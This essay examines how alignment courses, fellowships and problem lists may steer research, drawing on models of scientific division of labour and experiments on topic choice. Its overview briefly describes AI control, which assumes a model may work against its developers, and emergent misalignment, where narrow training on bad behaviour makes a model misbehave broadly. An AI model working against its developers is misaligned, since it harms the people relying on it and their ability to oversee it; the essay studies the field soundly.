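# How courses, training programs and open-problem lists shape alignment research

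## What courses, fellowships and problem lists are, and how they could influence research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers deliberate misuse, the security of AI systems and society's ability to cope when they fail. People usually enter alignment research through a course, a research fellowship or a published list of open problems. All three introduce newcomers to some questions and omit others. It is less clear whether they change what researchers go on to do or mostly reflect what was already popular.

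Alignment research has several main areas. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI systems. In "mechanistic" interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer the network's computations. Evaluations test what AI models can do or tend to do, especially dangerous abilities and behavior. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check, for instance by having two models argue against each other before a human judge. AI control is the study of how developers could still get useful work out of a model, on the assumption that it may be working against them. Some researchers build "model organisms", models that misbehave under controlled conditions, to see how failures arise. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what goals, agency and rational choice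 are, with future AI systems in mind.

Researchers disagree about where these areas begin and end, and about what "alignment" means. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarizes a data-driven survey in which Kirchner and colleagues found five clusters in the alignment literature: agents, tools such as language models, theoretical foundations, human values, and governance. Interpretability and scalable oversight come under tools. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) separate three meanings of alignment: reliably doing what users ask, not worsening harmful trends in society, and, for powerful future systems, not steering the world toward outcomes people would reject. They argue that these can conflict. For example, someone worried about misinformation would welcome a chatbot that makes fewer false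 statements, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object that the same change makes the system more competent. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) calls a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer wants, even if it fails for lack of ability.

Any claim about how much work an area gets depends on how the area is defined. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers, and they call the definitions they gave those models their main design decision. Under their definitions, a paper on discrimination counts as ethics, not safety. A neglected area is one that gets less work than it should by some stated standard, so anyone who calls an area neglected has to specify both the standard and what the area includes.

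### The main courses, fellowships and lists

A course is a taught or self-paced program of readings and exercises that isn't centered on a mentored research project. The best known is AGI Safety Fundamentals, which grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the range of human abilities). Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) set out eight weeks of readings for groups of four to six people with a facilitator, and reported about 150 participants in the latest round at the time. The team behind the course founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 (Bernardi, *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*). BlueDot Impact reports in *About us* that it has trained over 10,000 people since then across AI safety, governance and biosecurity. Student groups also run courses. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals*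 (2026), at MIT, is an eight-week reading group with no work between meetings. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is more intensive and teaches the programming side of machine learning. It received 571 applications for its eighth round, held in London in May and June 2026, and reported that 26 people finished.

In a research fellowship, newcomers spend weeks or months doing research under a mentor. AI Safety Camp goes back to at least 2018, the date of a post about the first camp listed on LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* page. Its eleventh edition, held online from January to April 2026, formed teams around preselected projects. MATS, which runs full-time in Berkeley and London, has taken 631 researchers since late 2021, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, and moved to three fellowships a year in 2026. It divides fellows into streams, each led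 by one mentor or mentoring team. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. Groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organized an early round with 18 projects in its first wave, and SPAR offered more than 130 for spring 2026. The AI company Anthropic started its Fellows Program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and now counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

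A problem list is a published set of open questions that its authors recommend to researchers, with or without funding. One of the first in alignment was the 2014 agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that sought mathematical frameworks to describe how an AI relates to its environment. Jha and colleagues cite it among the earliest uses of the term "alignment". "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" followed in 2016 and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" in 2021. Anwar and colleagues name both as forerunners of their 2024 list, which has 18 challenges and more than 200 questions.

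Many more lists have appeared since. Anthropic's alignment team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. The British government's AI Security Institute has an alignment agenda meant to turn gaps in existing approaches into well-defined problems for established academic fields, and the institute describes such problems by area for its Alignment Project. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives 16 challenges for models that anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) updates a list from the year before and draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Arb Research, a consultancy, instead publishes an annual map of who is working on what; the 2025 edition organizes about 800 links.

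### Four routes of influence

Courses, fellowships and problem lists could change research by showing newcomers what exists, making it easier to start, providing mentors and collaborators, and signaling which work will bring jobs or grants.

Information is the simplest of these, since nobody can choose a problem they have never heard of. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course promises researchers a map of the major open problems so they can work out which suit them. Thomas Larsen, a MATS fellow in 2022, says on MATS's website that his alternative to the program was studying infra-Bayesianism on his own because he liked math, with no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. (Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn when none of its hypotheses describes the world completely.) What a course leaves out can also matter. One early participant commented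 under Ngo's curriculum that they had assumed any superintelligence would pursue a large-scale goal until they did a reading on goals and agency, and that the revised required readings for that week were now based on that assumption. Ngo swapped in a different text.

Arb Research tried to make its map include early work that is hard to describe, but concedes that it mostly failed and captured problems on which one can already write a paper. A newcomer who relies on such a map will tend to find these problems first.

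The time it takes to start research in an area is easier to quantify. Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly for junior researchers, sized each question to fit a dissertation, and supplied the motivation and related work that a student would otherwise spend months assembling. ARENA asked its 2026 participants how long they would have needed to learn the same material alone. Their average answer was about 9.6 weeks, compared with five weeks of teaching. These are guesses from people who had just finished a program they enjoyed, and one of them valued the course for giving them the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than for its speed. The time saved applies only to what the course covers. ARENA's main taught weeks went to mechanistic interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) and evaluations. Someone drawn to agent foundations got no comparable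 head start, so entering that field now takes longer, relative to the fields ARENA teaches, than it did before.

Mentors shape projects more directly, though how much they decide varies. In the streams that MATS offered for summer 2026, the mentors for cybersecurity benchmarks set the direction and let fellows choose the tactics. An agent foundations mentor planned to agree on a topic with each fellow by the second week. In the largest shared stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitched projects, and fellows had about a week to try them out before stating their preferences. Fellows mostly choose from what mentors offer, so an area with few mentors can take few newcomers, even if many want to join. Fellowships also introduce people to each other. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, writes on MATS's website that Apollo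 "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because founders need to know and trust one another first. MATS chose that testimonial for its front page, which doesn't include people who felt the program had little effect on them.

Courses and fellowships can also influence research by offering jobs and funding. Fellows at Anthropic work on questions that match the company's research priorities, and over 35% of past fellows went on to join it full-time. BlueDot Impact introduces promising participants to hiring managers and has awarded $12.6 million in grants. Lists can also indicate, though less strongly, what work employers and funders value. Anthropic wrote its recommendations because its staff are often asked what research AI developers would find useful. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, published its agenda together with a call for proposals, and Casper and colleagues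 hope that their list will inform research funding. Lists can therefore show researchers what work is likely to be funded, even if they have taken no course and find none of the listed problems interesting.

### Telling selection from influence

Lists and programs would match later research even if they influenced nobody. Most lists come from people who are already active in the field. For *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic asked members of its alignment team to describe problems they thought important, and many of them would presumably have kept working on those problems without the post. Some lists are meant to influence research. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, for example, is meant to set an agenda and reduce duplicated effort, but that intention isn't evidence that it has done either.

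Emergent misalignment shows how hard it is to tell whether a problem list led to research or the research would have happened anyway. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave quite generally. On the website of Arb Research's review, the page *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* lists 17 papers under this heading. It also links to a post of open problems, which it describes as a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work". The post may have had that effect, but the finding was also surprising enough that people might have followed it up without a list of questions.

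Programs face the same difficulty, called selection, because people choose programs whose topics they already want to work on. At MATS, applicants choose streams by the research that interests them. ARENA advertises in fairly narrow channels to reach people who already know something about AI safety, and 8 of its 26 participants in 2026 came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. Six had confirmed full-time jobs in the field by the end of the course, but all six had received their offers before it began. Programs also pick the applicants who look most likely to succeed, and those applicants might well have succeeded elsewhere.

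A researcher's résumé doesn't show whether a fellowship changed her direction or she chose it because she was already headed that way. Suppose Mara, an invented newcomer with a physics degree, reads a problem list in January, spends the summer in an interpretability stream, and a year later has a job at an AI company and a published paper on one of the listed questions. If she had been teaching herself interpretability for a year and picked the stream for that reason, her record reflects selection. If she had been leaning toward agent foundations and took the interpretability stream because she found no mentor with a free place, it reflects influence. Telling the two apart requires knowing what she would have done without the list and the fellowship, which nobody observes. There are also cases in between. The fellowship might have brought her to the same paper a year sooner without changing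 her direction. Or it might have redirected her without changing the field, if the applicant who would otherwise have had her place would have written much the same paper.

With a hundred fellows like Mara, one can at least estimate the program's effect. Suppose 45 of them meant to work on interpretability when they applied, and 60 are doing so a year after the fellowship. Suppose also that among a hundred similar applicants whom the program narrowly turned away, the number rose from 45 to 55 over the same year, because the whole field was moving toward interpretability. The program then accounts for only about 5 of the 15 additional fellows working on interpretability. This estimate assumes that the two groups were alike to begin with, and it misses any effect of a problem list that both groups had read.

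Few sources come close to making that comparison, but several provide part of it. Formal models can show when sensible researchers would crowd onto the same problems without a list to guide them, but not how often this happens. Experiments that randomly vary what scientists see or are offered come closest to running both versions of Mara's life, though each tests only one kind of influence. A syllabus shows which topics a course could have promoted, but not which had a lasting effect on its students. Program records are much more useful when they include what people intended beforehand and what happened to rejected applicants. Surveys of alumni alone are weaker evidence. MATS's 2024 survey received responses from 72 people, 46% of the alumni of its first four programs, and those who had stayed in the field may have been more likely to respond.

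Publication counts can reveal concentration, meaning that a large share of researchers, papers or money goes to few areas, but not its cause. The history of a single list adds information about timing. If papers on a problem were already increasing before the list appeared, the list did not start the trend. The effects of funders' calls are easier to trace, because grants are dated and funded researchers can be compared with unsuccessful applicants. Only researchers' own accounts describe directly what would have happened otherwise, as Larsen's does, but they depend on memory and perhaps on gratitude. Mathematics, conservation and medicine have had problem lists for long enough to observe effects over decades, but their training and job markets work differently from those of alignment research.

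## Theory: why researchers crowd onto some problems

Researchers can crowd onto a problem even when no course or list points them to it. Philosophers and economists have modeled scientists who each choose a problem for sensible reasons of their own, and the resulting division of labor often differs from the one that would serve the field best. A concentration of alignment researchers on a few topics therefore doesn't prove that courses or problem lists put them there. The models also help identify when a list would reduce crowding and when it would add to it.

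### Two methods and a prize

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) considers what would happen if every scientist rationally backed whichever theory had slightly better evidence. The whole profession would switch sides as soon as the evidence shifted, and nobody would be left to develop the alternative. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on continental drift even though calculations seemed to show that no force could be large enough to move the continents. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from this, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable.

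In Kitcher's model, N chemists choose between two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. Each method has a "return function", p(n), the chance that it delivers the answer if n people use it. Kitcher assumes that everyone knows these chances, that at most one method will work, and that anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In the simpler version p(n) = p(1 − e^(−cn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and c measures how fast it responds to extra people. Early recruits add much more than later ones. The best number of people on method 1 is then N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/2c, which is close to half unless one method is far more promising or both respond slowly. If each chemist chooses the more promising method regardless of what the others do, they all end up on method 1.

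Kitcher then supposes that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of it. A crowd lowers each member's chance, so ambition spreads people out. Someone on method 1 compares her present chance, p₁(n)/n, with the chance she would have in the smaller group. If adding people quickly raises each method's chance of success, the chemists stop switching when about p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of them are on method 1. If method 1 is twice as promising as method 2, that is two-thirds of the chemists. This is still more than the best number, but method 2 now has a third of them instead of none.

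This correction can fail if a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher's second return function rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose that 30 chemists all use method 1. Method 2 needs 12 people to reach its full potential, which is 80% of method 1's. By Kitcher's formula, a chemist who switches alone cuts her chance of the prize by more than half, but if three switch together, each raises her chance by a quarter. Everyone can therefore stay on method 1 until somebody moves a group. Kitcher was thinking of laboratory directors, who take their students with them. A mentor who opens a fellowship stream in an empty area of alignment research does something similar by bringing in several fellows at once.

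In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) applied the same kind of reasoning to the priority rule, the custom of crediting only whoever makes a discovery first. He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way of allocating resources among research programs. The priority rule suits problems where a second solution adds little, such as finding the structure of a molecule, because it gives researchers a reason to avoid problems that someone else will probably solve first.

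Kitcher's and Strevens's accounts both assume that scientists know a great deal. On the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg says that he and Ryan Muldoon found that these results changed when they weakened two key assumptions only slightly. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that the defense of the priority rule assumes that published findings will hold up, while the rule discourages scientists from checking them.

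### Thirty researchers and two problems

Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, moved from methods to problems. Each researcher picks one problem, succeeds or fails independently of the others, and shares the credit equally with anyone else who succeeds. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, a student report that restates and extends the model, give the formula for the case in which all researchers are equally able. If k people work on a problem of value 1 and each solves it with probability p, each can expect credit of

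(1 − (1 − p)^k)/k.

The numerator is the chance that at least one of them succeeds.

In a simple example, thirty researchers choose between two problems of equal value. Each researcher who works on problem A has a 0.10 probability of solving it, and each who works on B has a 0.04 probability. The split is stable with 25 people on A and 5 on B, because nobody gains by switching. With 25 people, A has a 92.8% chance of being solved, so each of them expects an equal share of the credit, 0.928/25 = 0.0371. Anyone who moved to B would be the sixth person there and would expect 0.0362. The five on B expect 0.0369 each and would get 0.0360 by moving to A. With this split, the group solves 1.11 problems on average.

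An even split of 15 and 15 would do better, solving 1.25 problems on average, because a researcher's share of the credit differs from what she adds. The 25th person on A raises the chance of solving it by only 0.008, because one of the other 24 would probably have solved it anyway. As the sixth person on B, she would add 0.033, four times as much. Her expected credit is nearly the same on either problem, since on A she gets a share of the credit for what her colleagues would have achieved without her.

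The loss here is about 11% of the best result. According to Carmon and colleagues, Kleinberg and Oren proved that sharing credit equally can never do worse than half the best result. There is no such limit if credit isn't divided. Carmon and colleagues point out that two groups who publish the same finding at about the same time don't each get half the citations, and may even get more than one group alone would have. If everyone who solved a problem received full credit, all thirty researchers would choose A, and they would solve 0.96 problems on average. But when Carmon and colleagues added a penalty for being scooped, which spreads researchers out, the worst case for equally able researchers improved from half the best result to more than two-thirds.

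Kleinberg and Oren's main proposal is to change the credit attached to each problem. In the example, suppose a solution to B earned 1.7 times as much credit as a solution to A, although the two are worth the same to society. In an even split, each person on B would then expect 0.0519 units of credit, compared with 0.0509 after moving to A. People on A would also lose by switching, so the even split would be stable. Any multiple from about 1.67 to 1.77 has this effect. A rougher adjustment still captures most of the benefit. At 1.5 times the credit, 17 people settle on A and 13 on B, and they solve 1.245 problems on average.

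A funder could offer such a bonus as a prize or a larger grant, but choosing its size requires knowing each researcher's chance of solving each problem. Carmon and colleagues note that finding the best allocation is computationally hard in general and that someone must calculate the corrected credit rules centrally. Bergstrom, Foster and Song add in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) that Kleinberg and Oren found a broad class of cases in which no adjustment of credit produces the best allocation.

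### What a problem list would change

A list can also make a problem easier to work on. Suppose a list includes starter code for B that raises each researcher's chance of solving it from 0.04 to 0.06. The stable split becomes 19 on A and 11 on B, and the average number of problems solved rises from 1.11 to 1.36. Only about a third of this gain comes from the better odds of the five people already on B, and the rest comes from the six who join them.

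If the same two percentage points of help went to A, one more researcher would leave B, making the split 26 to 4, and the average would rise by less than 0.002.

| Chance per researcher | Stable split (A to B) | Problems solved | Best split (A to B) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.10, B 0.04 | 25 to 5 | 1.11 | 15 to 15 | 1.25 |
| Help for B: A 0.10, B 0.06 | 19 to 11 | 1.36 | 14 to 16 | 1.40 |
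| Help for A: A 0.12, B 0.04 | 26 to 4 | 1.11 | 14 to 16 | 1.31 |

With help for A, the gap between what the researchers achieve and what they could achieve grows from 0.14 to 0.20 problems. Better tools would let some people leave A without much reducing its chance of being solved, but the higher odds attract more people to it instead. So it matters which problems get the tutorials and the code. The ARENA course, which teaches interpretability, resembles help for A if that field already has more than its best share of researchers, and help for B if it has less. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the field has too many researchers or too few.

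Starter code also reduces the effort needed to begin. Bergstrom and colleagues model a race to solve one famous problem, in which each scientist chooses whether to enter. A scientist who enters expects a net gain of (V − xd)h/H − F, where V is the prize, x is the value lost by neglecting other work, d is the problem's difficulty, h is her "scientific capital" (her skill and resources), H is the total capital of everyone in the race, and F is the fixed effort of entering, such as months spent learning a technique. In their example, three linguists consider deciphering a newly found inscription. Alice has capital 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4, V − xd is 15, and F is 4. Once Alice and Bob are in, Carol would expect to lose 0.84 by joining them. If a tutorial cut F to 3, she would expect to gain 0.16 and join, and the expected time to a solution would fall by about a fifth. Whether her joining would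 be good for the field depends on what she would otherwise have done. She considers only her own gains and losses, not the effect on the people she displaces.

Researchers may also rush their work on popular problems. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* models scientists who decide whether to take up a project and how long to work on it before publishing. In the model, the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors, so researchers on those projects have the most reason to publish before the work is ready. A list that ranks problems by importance could increase this pressure if many readers act on it at once.

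### Sharing news too quickly

So far we have assumed that scientists know the odds from the start. In practice they learn the odds from one another's results, which a published list or a widely read review can spread quickly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in network models of scientists who share evidence. The lecture *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013) summarizes his conclusion that more communication isn't always better, because quick access to information can lead a community to abandon a good theory too early. If everyone hears about an unlucky run of early results at once, they may all drop the theory, and then nobody collects the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

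Zollman values isolation because it prolongs disagreement, which helps a community as long as the disagreement eventually ends. In a passage quoted on the page *transient diversity*, he describes two ways to prolong it, limiting the information people receive or starting them off with extreme opinions. Doing both makes the disagreement last too long, so the community does worse than with either one alone. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to many other mechanisms, including habit, garbled communication and sparse social networks, all of which delay agreement and give the group more time to search for solutions.

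Bergstrom and colleagues reach a related result with a model in which publishing partial results, as academics usually do, can delay the full solution to a problem. Some scientists take the credit for the easy stages and then leave, though they would have kept going if journals accepted only full solutions. Others may never start on the problem. In the model, sharing partial results would always bring the solution sooner if nobody could opt out.

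In alignment research, the danger would be that every newcomer reads the same early verdict on an approach. If course organizers drop an approach from a standard syllabus after two disappointing papers, each year's students start from the same conclusion. Laboratory experiments on exploration offer some evidence about how often this happens.

### Followers, mavericks and a programming error

The best-known argument for a mixture of research styles comes from a computer simulation in Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). They thought that scientists race to a single answer, such as the structure of DNA, less often than they work on slightly different questions within one topic and build on each other's results. Much of interpretability is closer to this second kind of science than to the example of the thirty researchers above, where a second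 solution adds nothing.

Weisberg and Muldoon represented a topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square stood for one approach, meaning a question and the instruments, methods of analysis and background theories used to study it. Most squares had no scientific significance, except in two regions where significance rose to a peak. Simulated scientists started outside these regions and could see only nearby squares. "Controls" ignored other scientists and looked for squares of greater significance. "Followers" preferred squares that others had already visited, and "mavericks" avoided them.

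Ten controls found both summits in 95 of 100 runs, after 6,075 rounds on average. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers did so in only 12% of runs. Ten mavericks found both in 99% of runs, after 80 rounds on average. Adding ten mavericks to a population of 400 followers raised the share of significant squares explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks open up new areas for followers. Since going one's own way presumably takes more resources, they thought the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

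Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) overturned much of this in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. They read the original code and found errors in how it carried out two of the three strategies. Under the published rule, controls in the plain should have walked in a straight line with an occasional turn, but in the program they stood still 98% of the time. They also tested strategies the original paper had left out. Ten scientists who wandered at random until they hit a hill, and then climbed it, found both summits in 98.9% of runs, in an average of only 249 rounds. Ten who walked in straight lines and never tried to climb succeeded even more often, but took 1,855 rounds.

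Random wandering was thus about 24 times faster than the strategy that had made mavericks look so impressive. The critique removes the evidence that the benefit comes from mixing styles, but it does not show that seeking novelty is useless, because mavericks were still faster than the wanderers on the reported figures. Alexander and colleagues also found cases where uniform populations outperformed mixed ones. They then tried more rugged landscapes with many dimensions, where learning from others helped only in particular circumstances. Whether learning from others helps on a real topic may depend on features of the topic that nobody can know in advance.

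Other models support diversity more strongly, but only under certain conditions. Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, distinguishes explorers, who try new approaches, from extractors, who work through the areas that explorers have opened. In her simulations, a mixture of the two helps unless scientists can move only to neighboring approaches, as in Weisberg and Muldoon's model. Newcomers to alignment research have put less work into existing approaches than established researchers have, and can probably move further. But too few of them may choose to explore. Heesen, in *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, models a choice between impact, speed and a high probability of success, and finds that scientists who maximize their own credit do not form particularly effective communities.

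### Where alignment research departs from the models

The chemists in Kitcher's model can recognize a correct structure. Credit for a solution, whether shared or reserved for the first to finish, requires someone to be able to tell who has solved the problem. In alignment research, telling whether a problem has been solved is often the hard part. Good behavior in a test is weak evidence of what a system is trying to do, and research on scalable oversight is about the difficulty of checking. A result in agent foundations may concern systems that nobody has built yet.

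In the thirty-researcher example, everyone may avoid a problem if its solutions are hard to recognize. Suppose reviewers recognize every solution to A but miss some solutions to B. With all thirty people on A, each expects 0.0319 in credit. A researcher who switches to B alone has a 0.04 chance of solving it, but if reviewers recognize fewer than about 80% of solutions to B, she expects less credit than she would get by staying, so nobody switches. The group then solves 0.96 problems on average instead of 1.11, even though everyone agrees that B matters as much as A. This is one possible explanation for John Wentworth's complaint that alignment researchers favor easy problems, and it holds even if nobody is lazy or mistaken about what is important.

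A problem list could help here by specifying in advance what would count as a solution. The British AI Security Institute's attempt to turn gaps into well-defined problems can be read as an example. But the well-defined version may be a different, easier problem. Researchers would then earn credit for solving it while the original stayed open, and a count of solved problems would overstate progress.

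The models also depend on researchers agreeing about what each problem is worth. Kitcher's general framework allows scientists to have different goals, but he sets this aside before calculating anything. Weisberg and Muldoon assume that everyone on a topic would judge significance in nearly the same way, which they admit is usually an idealization. Alignment researchers disagree about more than details, since the three meanings of alignment that Jha and colleagues distinguish can conflict. Work that one researcher counts as progress may therefore look harmful to another.

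Disagreement about how important each problem is affects the best split of researchers as well as the credit. With the original chances of 0.10 and 0.04, someone who thinks B is twice as important as A would want 10 people on A and 20 on B, while someone who thinks B is half as important would want the reverse. Both would say that B is neglected when 25 people work on A and only five on B. But someone who values B at slightly under a quarter of A would think that split is right.

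## Experiments and natural experiments on how scientists choose topics

The formal models leave open how strongly real scientists respond to information, money, prestige or each other. The best evidence comes from outside alignment research, where economists have run experiments and studied events that few scientists could have planned for, such as a colleague's early death or the collapse of the Soviet Union. None of the studies below tests a course or a problem list in alignment, and most follow established scientists, who have more to lose by changing topic than newcomers do. An effect could therefore have the same direction in alignment but be much larger or smaller.

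### A ruby in plain sight

Zollman's network models suggest that a community can abandon a good theory because bad news about it spreads too fast. According to *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024), accurate good news can also do harm. The streetlight effect is named after a story about someone who searches for lost keys under a lamp because that is where the light is.

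In one of their numerical examples, five people choose among five projects, once in each of two periods. Each project is worth nothing with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.1 and 15 with probability 0.2. People who choose the same project all receive its full value. After the first period, everyone learns the value of each project that somebody tried. If no one knows any project's value at the start, they spread out and find a project worth 15 about two-thirds of the time.

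Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Anyone who stays with it for both periods gets 12. Someone who tries an unknown project alone can expect 3.6 in the first period and 7.8 in the second, when she can return to the known project if the new one is worse. Her expected total is 11.4, so each person does better to stay. Yet exploring would lower her expected total by only 0.6 and raise that of each of the other four by 1.8. If all five explored, each could expect about 14.9.

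Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the idea online in December 2024 with 180 participants, recruited mainly from students in Vienna. Groups of five searched five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% probability), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). In one version, the gems paid 1, 6 and 11 respectively. In some rounds, the experimenters revealed the gem in one mountain before anyone chose. The results below come from the 480 rounds in which any number of players could share a mountain without reducing its value.

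| Revealed at the start | Hidden mountains explored | Diamond found, when there was one | Earnings as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| A topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| A ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| A diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

Groups that knew where to find a ruby earned more than uninformed groups in the first period, but in the second they lost more than this initial advantage. This happened even though nobody had misled them and each player's choice was reasonable on its own.

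The effect of revealing a ruby depended on how many players could profit from the same mountain. When only the first three to arrive were paid, revealing a ruby lowered the chance of finding a diamond by about 25 percentage points, though this estimate was significant only at the 10% level. When only one player could profit from each mountain, the experimenters found no significant effect. This fits Kitcher's model, in which competition for a prize pushes chemists away from the crowded method.

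To see whether the same thing happens in real research, Hoelzemann and colleagues studied the search for genes behind human diseases. In one of their examples, a 1982 study found a moderate link between a gene called APOA1 and Tangier disease, which causes very low HDL cholesterol. Researchers concentrated on that gene, and identified the one actually responsible, ABCA1, only in 1999. For Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, early studies found only weak links. Scientists searched more widely and had found the right gene by 1991, although the two diseases attracted similar numbers of papers.

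The larger dataset covers 5,519 diseases from 1980 to 2019. Diseases whose best gene before 2000 was of medium value were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a high-value gene by the end of the period than diseases that had only low-value genes at first, and finding one took 1.7 years longer. The paper's abstract gives a drop of 16 points, which is close to the estimate for the quarter of diseases with the fewest researchers. Among the quarter with the most researchers, the effect was small and statistically unclear, again as one would expect if competition encourages exploration.

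This evidence is weaker than the experiment. The ratings of genes reflect what was known in 2020, so scientists in the 1990s may not have considered a "medium" gene medium. Some diseases may also have no high-value gene to find, but when Hoelzemann and colleagues looked only at diseases for which somebody eventually found one, the delay remained. They also used the fact that laboratories tend to start with genes that humans share with mice, for convenience, so some early finds are a matter of luck. That method gives a drop of 60 points. But its comparison group includes diseases that already had a high-value gene before 2000, so the figure probably overstates how much worse a medium find is than a weak one.

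The experiment tests only the effect of information on people's choices. Its players had no laboratories or reputations to protect, so they resemble newcomers to alignment more than most scientists do. A syllabus that presents one method together with its encouraging results is like showing players where a ruby is. A list of open questions with no results attached is less likely to have the same effect, because it directs readers to questions nobody has investigated. Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights", meaning data that cover a whole area evenly. Arb Research's map of alignment work comes closest to this, though it has gaps in its coverage of early work.

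The experiment is also simpler than alignment research because a single visit to a mountain revealed its value, and everyone agreed on that value. A first project on a new approach to alignment seldom reveals much about how valuable the approach is. That makes exploring less rewarding, so researchers could be more drawn to a known method than participants were in Vienna. On the other hand, researchers who disagree about which method corresponds to the ruby won't all choose the same one.

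### The price of changing direction

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. He studied targeted calls for proposals on particular subjects from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. According to the American Council on Science and Health, he used grant data from 2002 to 2009 and measured how closely the wording of each scientist's earlier abstracts matched the research objectives in each call. This let him estimate how much more likely scientists were to apply when a call was closer to their past work, and when it offered more money.

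The similarity of a scientist's work to the call mattered much more. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, being in the top 1% for similarity affected the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. So even scientists at the 80th percentile mostly did not apply.

In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, reprinted that abstract in its post *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published abstract omits these figures and says that a small change requires a substantial amount of expected funding, but that targeted calls may more than repay their extra cost because more productive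 scientists pursue them. Myers did not assign calls to scientists at random, so his estimates rest on a statistical model of who applies, including how applicants react to the competition they expect.

Most of the price presumably compensates scientists for what they give up by switching. Myers (2019) points out in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that almost no major funder pays for the switch itself. Grants nearly always pay for producing research, so a scientist who wants to spend a year refocusing her laboratory has to find the money elsewhere. He suggests that this may keep some scientists stuck on poor topics.

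A dollar should redirect more people in alignment research than in medicine, though Myers's data can't be used to estimate how many more. A fellowship that supports a physicist while she learns interpretability pays for her to switch fields. She has no laboratory to re-equip or specialized staff to retrain, and unlike an established NIH researcher, she may have no grant for her old topic to fall back on. Myers's result applies better to senior researchers and future mentors. If they are as reluctant to move as medical scientists, a funder who wants more work in a neglected area may do better to recruit new people than to persuade established researchers to switch.

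The terms of funding can matter as well as the amount. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered a nationally representative sample of academic researchers a hypothetical grant, varied its features at random, and asked how it would change their research strategy. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger and longer grants both made researchers less concerned with speed, which Myers and Tham take as a sign that much of the racing in science is for resources.

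The grants were hypothetical, and people may behave differently with real ones. But because the grants were varied at random, differences in the answers come from the grants and not from the kinds of people who receive them. Newcomers to alignment rarely have tenure, so longer funding alone might not lead them to riskier topics. A fellowship of a few weeks or months also gives them a strong reason to pick something they can finish quickly.

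### Topics after a prize

Prizes can draw attention to a topic without paying anyone to work on it. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) followed 11,539 topics, from 19 disciplines, in which researchers had won one of 405 prizes between 1970 and 2007. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for ten years before the prize on six measures, including papers, citations, new entrants and the number of highly cited scientists.

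The prizewinning topics had outgrown the matched topics within a year. After ten years, they were producing 40% more papers, attracting 37% more new entrants, and had 47% more of the discipline's most cited scientists. Nearly half of the entrants were just starting their careers, which makes the study unusually relevant to alignment research, a field with many newcomers. However, about 40% of prizewinning topics failed to outgrow their matches.

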